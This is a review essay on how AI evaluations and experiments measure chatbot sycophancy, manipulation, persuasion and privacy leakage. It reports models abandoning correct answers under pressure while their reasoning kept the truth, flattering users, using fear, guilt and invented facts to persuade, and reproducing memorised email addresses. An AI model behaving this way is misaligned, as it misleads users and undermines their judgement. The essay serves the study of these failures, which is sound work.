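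That comparison is becoming harder to make because most US adults now read the AI summaries above search results. If researchers told the control group in a new trial to search as they normally would, many participants would also read AI-written answers.

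## Do tests of flattery catch what happens over a long conversation?

A chatbot can give a correct answer and then abandon it when a user objects. Researchers count this as sycophancy, along with echoing a user's opinions, praising work that doesn't deserve it, and endorsing conduct that most people would criticise. Early tests looked for these behaviours in a single reply. Newer tests use longer conversations, and most of the failures come after the first reply. But the simulated users in these tests are designed to push hard, so the failure rates don't show how often a chatbot flatters people in ordinary use.

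A model can be prone to one kind of sycophancy and not another. Klem and Peters (2026) point out in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that two well-known tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which tests whether a model changes its answers when challenged, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests how a model responds to people who describe their own behaviour.

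### From a single prompt to scripted objections

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known early studies of flattery, tested whether a model dropped a correct answer or repeated a user's mistake after the user stated a view or objected once. The study linked this behavior to training, because both people and the automated systems that imitate their preferences tend to reward agreement. Such tests can isolate the effect of a user's opinion, but they don't show what happens when the user keeps arguing.

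SycEval, from 2025, adds stronger objections. A model answers a mathematics or medical question and then replies to four rebuttals, which range from a plain contradiction to one with a made-up citation. Another language model marks the answers, and any change from right to wrong or from wrong to right counts as sycophancy. SYCON Bench, also from 2025, continues the pressure for five rounds. In its debate setting, the user repeats a disagreement word for word, and testers record when the model first abandons its side and how often it switches.

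### Flattery about a person's conduct

A question such as whether you treated a friend badly has no answer key. *ELEPHANT* (2025) tests replies to such questions using the sociological idea of face, the self-image people want others to accept. The current test covers four behaviours, including validating the user's feelings or actions, softening criticism, and accepting the user's description of the situation without challenge. An LLM judge checks for these three in replies to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

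The fourth behaviour is telling each person in a conflict that they did nothing wrong. This is better evidence of flattery than a warm tone, although in some quarrels neither person is to blame.

Klem and Peters ran these tests on four chatbots through both the API and the chat window, and collected 57,000 replies. The combined rate of sycophancy across all four behaviours was higher in the chat window for ChatGPT (81.6% against 63.6% through the API), Claude (63.8% against 45.4%) and Gemini (57.4% against 47.1%). It was lower there for DeepSeek, which sided with both parties in 43.0% of conflicts in the chat window and 82.3% through the API. Wang and colleagues had already found a large gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same kind of test, so an API score for flattery predicts the app's behaviour poorly. Klem and Peters collected only one reply per conversation, so their results don't show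 whether the gap grows as people keep talking.

### Up to 25 rounds of pressure

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced SYCON Bench's scripts with a simulated user that reacts to each reply. This user holds either a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, or a stereotype about a group of people. It argues for up to 25 exchanges, and must make a new argument each time and never concede. The conversation ends early if the model collapses, meaning it states the user's belief as a general truth in its own voice.

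| Model | False beliefs: collapsed within 5 exchanges | Within 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed within 5 exchanges | Within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model failed to give the correct position in its first reply, before any pressure. The definition of collapse is otherwise strict. One model wrote that not everyone in a certain country is out to get you, but that you should act as if they are. This didn't count, because the model hadn't stated the stereotype as a fact. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own results may be biased, although its verdicts matched a human's on 88% of a sample of 100 replies.

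A test limited to five exchanges would clearly have missed many failures. The later failures don't prove that models weaken as a conversation continues, because a cumulative failure rate can never fall. GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed on 25 of the 100 false beliefs in the first five exchanges, on 27% of the remaining 75 in the next five, and then on 15%, 11% and 17% of those still left in each later block. Every new exchange gave it another chance to fail, but its resistance didn't steadily wear away. The beliefs it still resisted may also have been the easiest to reject. Gemini 3.1 Pro did get worse at first, collapsing on 51% of the beliefs in the first five exchanges and on 86% of the rest in the next five.

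How the user argued mattered, as did the number of exchanges. Within five exchanges, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the false beliefs with SYCON Bench's fixed scripts and on 50% with the adaptive user. Across the models, emotional appeals weakened a model's position 44.3% of the time, compared with 21.6% for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so other differences between those moments may explain part of this gap.

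Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, so Tang and colleagues could check whether that reasoning still contained the correct position when a model gave in to the user. It did in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed, depending on the model and the type of belief. A model that does well on factual questions may therefore still tell a persistent user something false.

Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 rounds without giving in. SPINE is a good test of how much pressure a model can withstand, but it doesn't measure how often users apply that much pressure.

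### FIGS and its two scores

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations closer to everyday requests, such as help with a complaint at work or a message to the family. The benchmark has 500 scenarios in six areas of life. Each scenario gives a simulated user a character, a set of facts and a plan for five messages, which the user adapts to the model's replies. The model sees only the messages and writes five replies. The researchers call this a ten-turn conversation because they count messages and replies separately, whereas one turn in SPINE includes a message and its reply.

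An LLM judge scores each conversation for sycophancy and for what the researchers call calibrated validation. Sycophancy includes giving way without new evidence, praising the user too much, giving advice that the evidence doesn't justify and burying an unwelcome conclusion. A model fails on calibrated validation if it ignores or misrepresents feelings the user has shared, or overrides the user's decisions. These failures appear as "coldness" in the table below.

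In the researchers' main example, a team lead is frustrated with a colleague who missed a deadline and believes the delay was deliberate. A model is sycophantic if it agrees without evidence, and cold if it points out the lack of evidence but ignores the frustration.

The researchers tested eight models with two system prompts. The baseline prompt describes a general-purpose assistant, while the accuracy prompt instructs the model to stick to the evidence and keep its position unless the user offers a new reason to change it. They measured sycophancy rates in 390 scenarios and coldness rates in the other 110.

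| Model | Sycophancy, baseline | Sycophancy, accuracy prompt | Coldness, baseline | Coldness, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | 0.8% | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 53.8% | 7.2% | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 16.2% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
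| Kimi K3 | 59.7% | 22.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |

Many of these failures were small. The judge scores from 1 to 4, where 1 is a pass and 2 is a limited lapse, such as one exaggerated compliment in otherwise sound advice. About two-thirds of the baseline sycophancy failures scored 2. If only scores of 3 and 4 count as failures, the baseline rate falls to 31% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 7% for Grok 4.6 and 5% for GPT-6-Astra.

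The accuracy prompt greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but it also caused a statistically clear increase in coldness in five of them. A user who worries only about flattery might still prefer the accuracy prompt, but someone who has just described a bereavement might not.

The researchers also wrote a third prompt that kept most of the accuracy rules and added instructions to acknowledge what the user is going through. With this prompt, GPT-6-Astra was sycophantic in 8.2% of scenarios and never cold, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in 24.9% and cold in 0.9%. The researchers adjusted the prompt to do well under their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

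For each sycophancy failure, the judge quoted the sentence that showed it most clearly. Of the quotes the researchers could locate, 94% came after the first reply. An even spread over five replies would put 80% there, but the quoted failures became more common as the conversation went on. With the baseline prompt, 6% were in the first reply and 31% in the fifth. Some problems may have begun before the quoted sentence, since the clearest failure isn't always the earliest. The most common failure, giving way to pressure, also can't happen until the user has pushed back. A single-turn test would still miss almost all the failures that FIGS found.

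Part of the decline may have causes other than flattery. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies late in a conversation with their replies to the same request on its own. For nine of ten models, an LLM judge preferred the standalone reply more often, although the user only asked related questions and applied no pressure. To measure how much flattery contributes, testers would need to compare conversations of the same length with and without pressure.

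### How the scenarios raise the failure rates

Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of every scenario and ran both on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If the model failed one version and passed the other, they kept the one it failed. If it failed both or passed both, they chose at random. This makes the benchmark harder than the full pool of scenarios. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of failing any given version. It will fail at least one of two in 1 − 0.75² of cases, or about 44%, so it would have failed about 44% of the versions kept, compared with 25% of the full pool.

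The effect on a new run is smaller, because a model that fails a scenario once may pass it the next time. When the researchers repeated 100 sycophancy scenarios three times with three models, only 49% to 62% of the scenarios got the same verdict every time. The overall rates moved by 3 to 5 points, so they are much more reliable than the result of any one conversation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate may be too high compared with those of the other seven models in the table, because the researchers selected scenarios that it failed.

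The pressure was also part of the design. A language model revised each plan over five rounds, checking, among other things, that the pressure would continue after a careful reply. Another check ensured that the model being tested had a real opportunity to fail. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 64.4% therefore doesn't measure how often it flatters people in everyday conversations. Average sycophancy rates barely varied with the scenarios' labels for how much was at stake and how hard the user pushed, staying between 46.5% and 48.6%. The topic mattered more, with models failing 57% of the scenarios about family and friends and 30% of those about science and technology.

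The baseline prompt may raise the rates too. It describes a warm, witty "AI friend" that makes the user feel heard, although it also tells the model to avoid ungrounded flattery. People who use ChatGPT or Gemini get a different system prompt, so the rate of flattery they see may be higher or lower.

### When is agreement a failure?

Imagine that someone tells a chatbot they are hurt because their brother missed their birthday dinner, and they think he did it on purpose. The chatbot says that this sounds painful, but that a missed dinner doesn't prove he meant it. The user then shares a message from the brother saying he stayed away to punish them. The chatbot replies that he did mean it, and suggests talking to him before deciding what to do.

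Under the FIGS rules, this chatbot should pass on both scores because it acknowledged the user's feelings and changed its position only when it had good evidence. SYCON Bench counts the second reply as a flip because the chatbot switched sides. ELEPHANT's validation measure would probably flag the first reply just for recognising that the user was hurt.

Pulipaka and colleagues found the same disagreement in real model conversations. They applied SYCON Bench's scoring to 55 of their own scenarios in which the user presents valid new evidence. The scoring recorded a flip in 25, but the FIGS judge flagged no problem in 14 of those. This comparison isn't entirely fair to SYCON Bench, because its own scripts never give the model a good reason to change its position.

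The problem is more serious for SycEval, which counts a model as sycophantic even when it corrects its own mistake. The researchers repeated part of that test with GPT-5.6-Luna on 400 questions. At the strongest level of pressure, the original grading model flagged 93 answers as sycophantic, and about half of these had changed from wrong to right. When a newer model graded the same answers, it flagged only 40. The measured rate therefore depended heavily on the grader as well as on the definition of sycophancy.

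The dispute over ELEPHANT is mainly about whether it mistakes warmth for flattery. Pulipaka and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna write 50 pairs of replies. Both replies in each pair opened with the same sympathetic sentence, but one reached a fair conclusion and the other took the user's side. ELEPHANT's validation measure flagged all 50 fair replies and 48 of the flattering ones. Its measure of whether a reply accepts the user's framing did better, flagging 10% of the fair replies and 88% of the flattering ones. The researchers then had the same model write 200 deliberately cold replies. ELEPHANT's validation measure flagged only 2.5% of them, while the FIGS judge rated 56.5% as too cold. A company that tried only to lower its ELEPHANT scores could therefore end up with a chatbot that is too cold.

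These replies were designed to expose a weakness, and the comparison left out ELEPHANT's test for siding with both parties, which doesn't penalise warmth. Klem and Peters report that ELEPHANT acknowledges the other three behaviours are sometimes appropriate. That is one reason the test uses posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault.

FIGS may miss the opposite problem, a model that stubbornly rejects good evidence. Under one of its rules, a model should change its mind when the user provides good evidence, and the judge recorded no violations of this rule in 16 runs. The models may have followed it every time. However, the judge is instructed to look for unsupported claims that favour the user, so it could pass a model that broke the rule.

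People don't fully agree on these judgements either. Two annotators scoring the same FIGS conversation gave the same score only slightly more than half the time, although they were rarely more than one point apart. The automated judge agreed with the annotators' median score at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

### What flattering replies do to people

A sycophancy score matters more if flattery changes what people think or do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and it also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. An earlier version (2025) describes two experiments in detail.

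In one of these, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined being the person the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either supported that person or agreed with the forum. On a seven-point scale, people who read the supportive reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right. They were also about 1.5 points less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

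In the other experiment, which was closer to normal use, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had modified the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than those who talked to the other version, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. The effects were smaller than for imagined conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own conflicts.

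In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. A user's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot gave honest advice.

The experiments compared flattering AI replies with another kind, so they can't separate how much flattery raised people's confidence from how much the other replies lowered it. They also measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone later apologised. Because every live conversation lasted eight rounds, the results don't show whether the effect grows over a longer one.

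### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had already learned that user ratings can mislead. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

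OpenAI's tests before the release had generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and decided to trust the positive results. In training the update, it had also made new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI concluded that this had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy under control.

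In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply when they read it, but not whether it was good for them a week later. Longer tests would help with that, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that they were needed to catch this model's sycophancy, and even a single-turn test might have caught it.

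## Can fixed prompts show whether a chatbot will manipulate the person using it?

A chatbot could influence people by flattering, frightening or misleading them, or by making them feel guilty. Someone who worries about this may want to know whether a chatbot would manipulate people if told to, whether it does so unasked, or whether its attempts change what people believe and do. Fixed prompts can help show what a model attempts, because the evidence is in the text it writes, but only an experiment with people can show how that text affects them.

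### Why persuasion isn't always manipulation

A chatbot that explains why a changing mole needs a doctor's attention is trying to persuade, and most users would want it to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion works only if the person still finds the reasons convincing after examining them, while manipulation bypasses that examination. Because the difference is in the method, a chatbot can manipulate someone into a good decision, such as seeing a doctor, by inventing a frightening statistic about moles.

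Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two harms. Trying to bypass someone's judgement is a harm in itself, even if the attempt fails. A second harm follows if the person changes a belief or a choice to their own disadvantage. The EU's AI Act mainly addresses the second harm, since it prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

A test can't distinguish manipulation from good arguments if it measures only how far opinions move, and examining only what the model writes doesn't show whether anyone was affected.

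### Fixed prompts

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known fixed-prompt test of chatbot manipulation. It applies to chatbots the idea of a dark pattern, a design that steers users against their own intentions, such as a website that hides its cancel button. The researchers wrote 660 prompts, with help from language models, to bring out six kinds of behaviour. They sent each prompt once to each of 14 models, and three other language models judged the replies.

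| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rewording it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Presenting itself as a person or as having feelings | 35% |
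| Brand bias | Favouring its own developer's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views at the expense of honesty | 13% |

The overall average was 48%, with models ranging from 30% to 61%. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke the behaviour, so these aren't rates for ordinary conversations. They are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts, although all 14 models date from 2024 or earlier.

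Some categories are also a poor match for what users mean by manipulation. In harmful generation, the user asks for the content, so the user isn't the one being misled. Leaving this category out changes some of the rankings. GPT-4o scored slightly worse overall than Gemini 1.5 Flash (55% compared with 53%), but it did better across the other five categories, averaging about 50% compared with about 57% for Gemini. A model could also fail the sneaking category because it summarizes badly, even if the change in meaning served nobody's interests.

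The judges may have been biased themselves. The Gemini judge, for instance, rated Gemini models' brand bias as less deceptive than the other two judges did. Kran and colleagues also couldn't systematically test the products' private system prompts. They therefore overstate their results when they describe the Claude 3 family as the safest for users to interact with. Those models had the lowest average rates on these prompts, but the test didn't follow any users.

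### Telling a model to persuade

*DarkBench* mostly tests what a model does when it isn't told to manipulate. The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), from *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), uses a system prompt that tells the model to persuade the user of one of 600 statements, which range from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for serious violence. GPT-4o plays a user who starts out disagreeing, and another copy of GPT-4o decides whether each of the model's messages is an attempt to persuade.

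Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements, but results varied widely on the most harmful ones. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried on about 30% of them, GPT-4o tried on 59 out of 100, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused almost all. GPT-4o refused every direct request for help with the same acts, so its safeguards evidently covered harmful help much better than harmful persuasion.

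A researcher studying the danger to users might object that most of them would reject such arguments. Kowal and colleagues reply that an attempt that fails with one person may work with another, and that a model can easily make a huge number of attempts. This is a good reason to count attempts, especially on subjects where measuring success would be unethical, but the count doesn't estimate how many people would change their minds.

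APE also counts honest arguments, such as trying to convince someone of a true fact, so a high rate on the harmless statements is no cause for concern. The judge couldn't reliably grade how strong an attempt was, so the test records only whether there was one. In deciding whether there was an attempt, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 84% of the time.

The choice of simulated user also had some effect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o as the user in a separate run, GPT-4o's rate of attempts on the most harmful statements rose from 64% to 71%. Longer conversations lowered the rate because the models drifted off the subject or began to agree with the user, whereas the flattery tests found more failures as conversations went on.

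For an ordinary user, APE is most relevant to chatbots that someone else has set up. A company or a political group could write a system prompt telling a model to change people's minds, and the person chatting with it might never see that prompt. APE shows whether the model would follow such an instruction, but not how often a chatbot without one would try to influence its user.

### Written arguments

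To find out whether persuasion works, testers need to ask people their views before and after. Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) is an early example. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in favour of it, and rated their support again. The 56 claims were about subjects on which few people have firm views, such as rules for space exploration. Claude 3 Opus's arguments were about as persuasive as those by non-expert human writers, and newer models were generally more persuasive than older ones.

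Most readers either didn't change their rating or changed it by one point. Anthropic also tried to replace the readers with language models, but the models' scores didn't correlate well with people's judgements. This is a reason to be cautious about any automated test of how persuasive a message is.

The most persuasive arguments overall came from a prompt that allowed the model to invent facts and sources. But each reader in Anthropic's study saw only one argument and couldn't reply to it, and the company didn't check whether changes in opinion lasted or affected what readers did.

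### Live conversations about politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran much larger experiments with live conversations, published in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Their three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. According to the 2025 preprint, participants came from Prolific, a paid-survey website, and took part between December 2024 and May 2025.

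Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that was trying to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. They had to exchange at least two messages and could exchange up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

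Conversations changed people's opinions more than written messages did. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the conversation moved them by 3.6 points more. A test like Anthropic's, in which people only read an argument, would understate how persuasive the same model can be in a chat.

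The researchers then looked for what made a model more persuasive and had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
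| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, in open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −10 to −16 points in the most persuasive models |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 points | Higher, among models given the same conversational training |
| Training open models on successful conversations | +0.3 points, which could be chance | +4.9 points |

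Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. The models received information such as a person's initial opinion, age and political views, so this result doesn't support the fear that a few personal details make a chatbot irresistible. It doesn't show how much more persuasive a chatbot might become using what it learns from months of private conversations.

Models were more persuasive when instructed to use evidence than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. They also tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. The number of such claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions.

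Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training were less accurate. The researchers estimated that combining the best of each would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. These conversations would contain about seven inaccurate claims each (30% of 22.5), compared with about one (16% of 5.6) in the average conversation.

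False claims may not be what changed people's minds. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that inaccurate ones made a conversation more persuasive. They also told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. That instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying works, though the result seems to contradict Anthropic's.

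Whether these models manipulated people is debatable. They mostly gave reasons, and nobody had told most of them to deceive, but few people could check 22 claims during a short chat. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that participants were largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate, and that the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A persuader can therefore get past people's scrutiny without intending to, by making more claims than people can assess.

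The same study gives stronger evidence that volume matters. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them beforehand. The researchers later coached the debaters and limited the AI to a human pace and message length. The AI then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

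### Do manipulative tactics work?

None of these political experiments was designed to compare manipulation with honest persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues came closer in a study of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds or a choice between two fictitious health supplements.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. In the first, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the second, it had the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information. The third group read cards with arguments that also favoured one side. Comparing the first two groups can show what the tactics added to an AI's ordinary efforts to persuade, which a comparison with no persuasion could not show.

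An LLM judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal. A model can evidently use these tactics even when its instructions only give it a side to argue for.

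The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the side the model or the cards favoured.

| Subject | Model told to use manipulative tactics | Model with only a hidden goal | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | About 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many replies when told to, but the difference in how many people switched sides was small enough to be chance. The difference in switching on investment was also small enough to be chance, though the instruction to manipulate did make people who already preferred the model's goal more likely to strengthen that preference. On health, the instruction made a clear difference to how many people switched.

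The researchers also measured actions, such as signing a petition, giving up part of a bonus or investing it. None of the six comparisons showed a clear difference between the two versions of the model. For example, 62% of people invested some of their bonus in their chosen strategy after talking with the manipulative version, compared with 60% after the other version and 52% after reading the cards. Most of the increase over the cards therefore occurred even when the model had no instructions to manipulate.

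Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative tactics doesn't consistently predict their effect. This is a good reason not to measure harm by counting tactics, but the study doesn't show that tactics are ineffective. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so results on the other topics can show the effect of the instruction but not of the number of tactics. On health, the instruction may have changed more than the model's tactics. People rated that version of the model as more knowledgeable and helpful, which could also explain why it changed more minds.

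People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are correlations, and the causation could partly run the other way. A model might appeal to fear or guilt because the person is already resisting.

The count is also uncertain. The judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but it agreed with ordinary people on only 57% of harder cases. Experts agreed with the judge more than with ordinary people, though not closely. If the judge often misidentifies tactics, a real link between tactics and changed minds will look weaker than it is.

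### What a low score leaves open

If a chatbot showed no manipulative behaviour on any of *DarkBench*'s prompts, that would be good evidence that it resists those provocations in its first reply. It would be little evidence of how the chatbot behaves after someone has used it every evening for a month, when it may have stored details of their life and they may have come to rely on it.

Even a low rate of manipulation can add up over time. Akbulut and colleagues tested a version of the model that had no side to argue for and was meant only to help a simulated user decide. It used at least one manipulative tactic in 1.9% of its replies. At that rate, a person who received 20 replies a day would see about 11 such replies in 30 days. Some could be the judge's mistakes, and the person might ignore the rest. The simulated users also seem to have prompted more tactics than real people did, since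 the version told to manipulate used them in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users.

A chatbot can also get a high score without manipulating its users. It may behave badly on a prompt that almost nobody would write, or follow instructions to manipulate that its own company would never give it.

### How long do the effects last?

One month after the first of the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on the paid participants' opinions remained. That is substantial for a conversation of a few minutes, and it makes it less likely that participants had just said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

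Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the contest with human experts again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the same political positions. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. These results aren't directly comparable with the one-month result, because the models and issues were different, but they suggest that most of the effect of one conversation disappears within a year.

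The effects on people's actions followed a similar pattern. In another part of the study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more on average than a control group, and about 15 pence more than those who talked with professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

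A shift in opinion is also a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But across two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, they found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. A test that measures only opinions could miss a chatbot that is good at getting people to act, or flag one that isn't.

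The effects could be smaller or larger in daily life than in these experiments. The participants were paid to take part, and in the contest with human experts they spent a median of 14 minutes discussing a subject the researchers had assigned. Many people would close the window much sooner. But a person who talks with the same chatbot every day could hear similar arguments again before the first effect has faded. An experiment with a single conversation can't show whether repetition would maintain the effect, strengthen it or make people tired of the arguments.

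In the AI Security Institute's comparison of chatbots with internet search, even the persuasive chatbots left people better informed. Someone could therefore end a conversation both knowing more and closer to the chatbot's position. A researcher would need evidence about how the chatbot changed that person's mind to call it manipulation.

### Companion chatbots

The experiments provide the least evidence about people who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that tens of millions of people report using AI companions. It also notes that research has begun to move from mass-produced misleading content towards subtler influence, including emotional exploitation. The number of users shows that many people could be exposed to such influence, but not how many it has harmed.

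*DarkBench* touches on this with its prompts on user retention, which the models failed 77% of the time on average. But the general-purpose models it tested aren't companion products, and a friendly reply to one prompt is different from months of encouragement to keep talking. Kran and colleagues cite research that found humanlike chatbots reduced loneliness, so a test that counted all warmth as manipulation would penalise something that may help people.

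Results from political conversations can't replace this evidence either. In the contest with human experts, persuaders and participants were strangers, and the researchers point out that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings they didn't study. Their results differed between policy, investment and health, and between India and the other two countries, so there is little reason to assume that any of them would apply to companion chatbots.

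Testing the worst cases would be unethical because researchers would have to try to make lonely people dependent on a chatbot. They could instead recruit people who already use a companion chatbot and randomly give some of them a version that doesn't press them to stay. After several weeks, the researchers could compare how much time and money each group had spent on the chatbot, how often participants had seen other people, and whether they were content with those choices.

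## Do privacy tests cover what people mean by privacy?

People who confide in a companion chatbot, or ask any chatbot about a rash or a debt, share information they may not want others to have. If they ask whether the chatbot will keep it private, they could mean several things.

| What a user may mean | Model behaviour or company practice? | Where to find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It repeats personal data from its training text | Model behaviour, though the company chose the text | Extraction tests |
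| It tells one person what it learned from another | Model behaviour, which also depends on the product's memory and connected apps | Tests based on contextual integrity |
| It works out private facts that I never stated | Model behaviour | Inference tests |
| The company stores, reads, trains on or sells my chats | Company practice | Policies, settings, court orders, regulators' findings |
| My chats become public through a fault or a sharing feature | Company practice | Breach reports, checks of the product |

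### Personal data from the training text

Language models learn from text that contains names, addresses and phone numbers, and they can reproduce some of it word for word. In an extraction test, researchers send prompts and look for training text in the replies. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes a measure that counts a passage only if the model reproduces it exactly.

For *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted an open model, GPT-J-6B, 5,000 times with only an empty email header. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, which were part of the model's training text. The researchers had to check each address against that text because a model asked to continue "please send an email to" almost always writes something that looks like an address, and an invented address is a hallucination rather than a leak.

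Outsiders can rarely check whether a leading chatbot is repeating its training text, because its developer doesn't publish that text. A test that counts only exact matches also misses cases where a model gives a private person's address in different words. And a model that has learned to refuse such requests may still have memorised private details, even if it scores low.

### When is it wrong to pass something on?

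Newer tests mostly concern information that the user supplies. Many are based on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory that sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. A patient's medical history can properly go to a doctor, but the doctor violates those norms by giving it to an insurer for marketing. Whether sharing is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms.

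Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant that she has epilepsy while asking about her medication. Months later, she asks it to email her manager that she will miss Tuesday afternoon for a medical appointment. A tester would require the email to mention the absence and leave out the diagnosis.

| What the assistant writes | Mentions the absence | Reveals the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| "I have a medical appointment on Tuesday and will be out from 1 pm." | Yes | No |
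| "I'll be out from 1 pm on Tuesday for an appointment about my epilepsy." | Yes | Yes |
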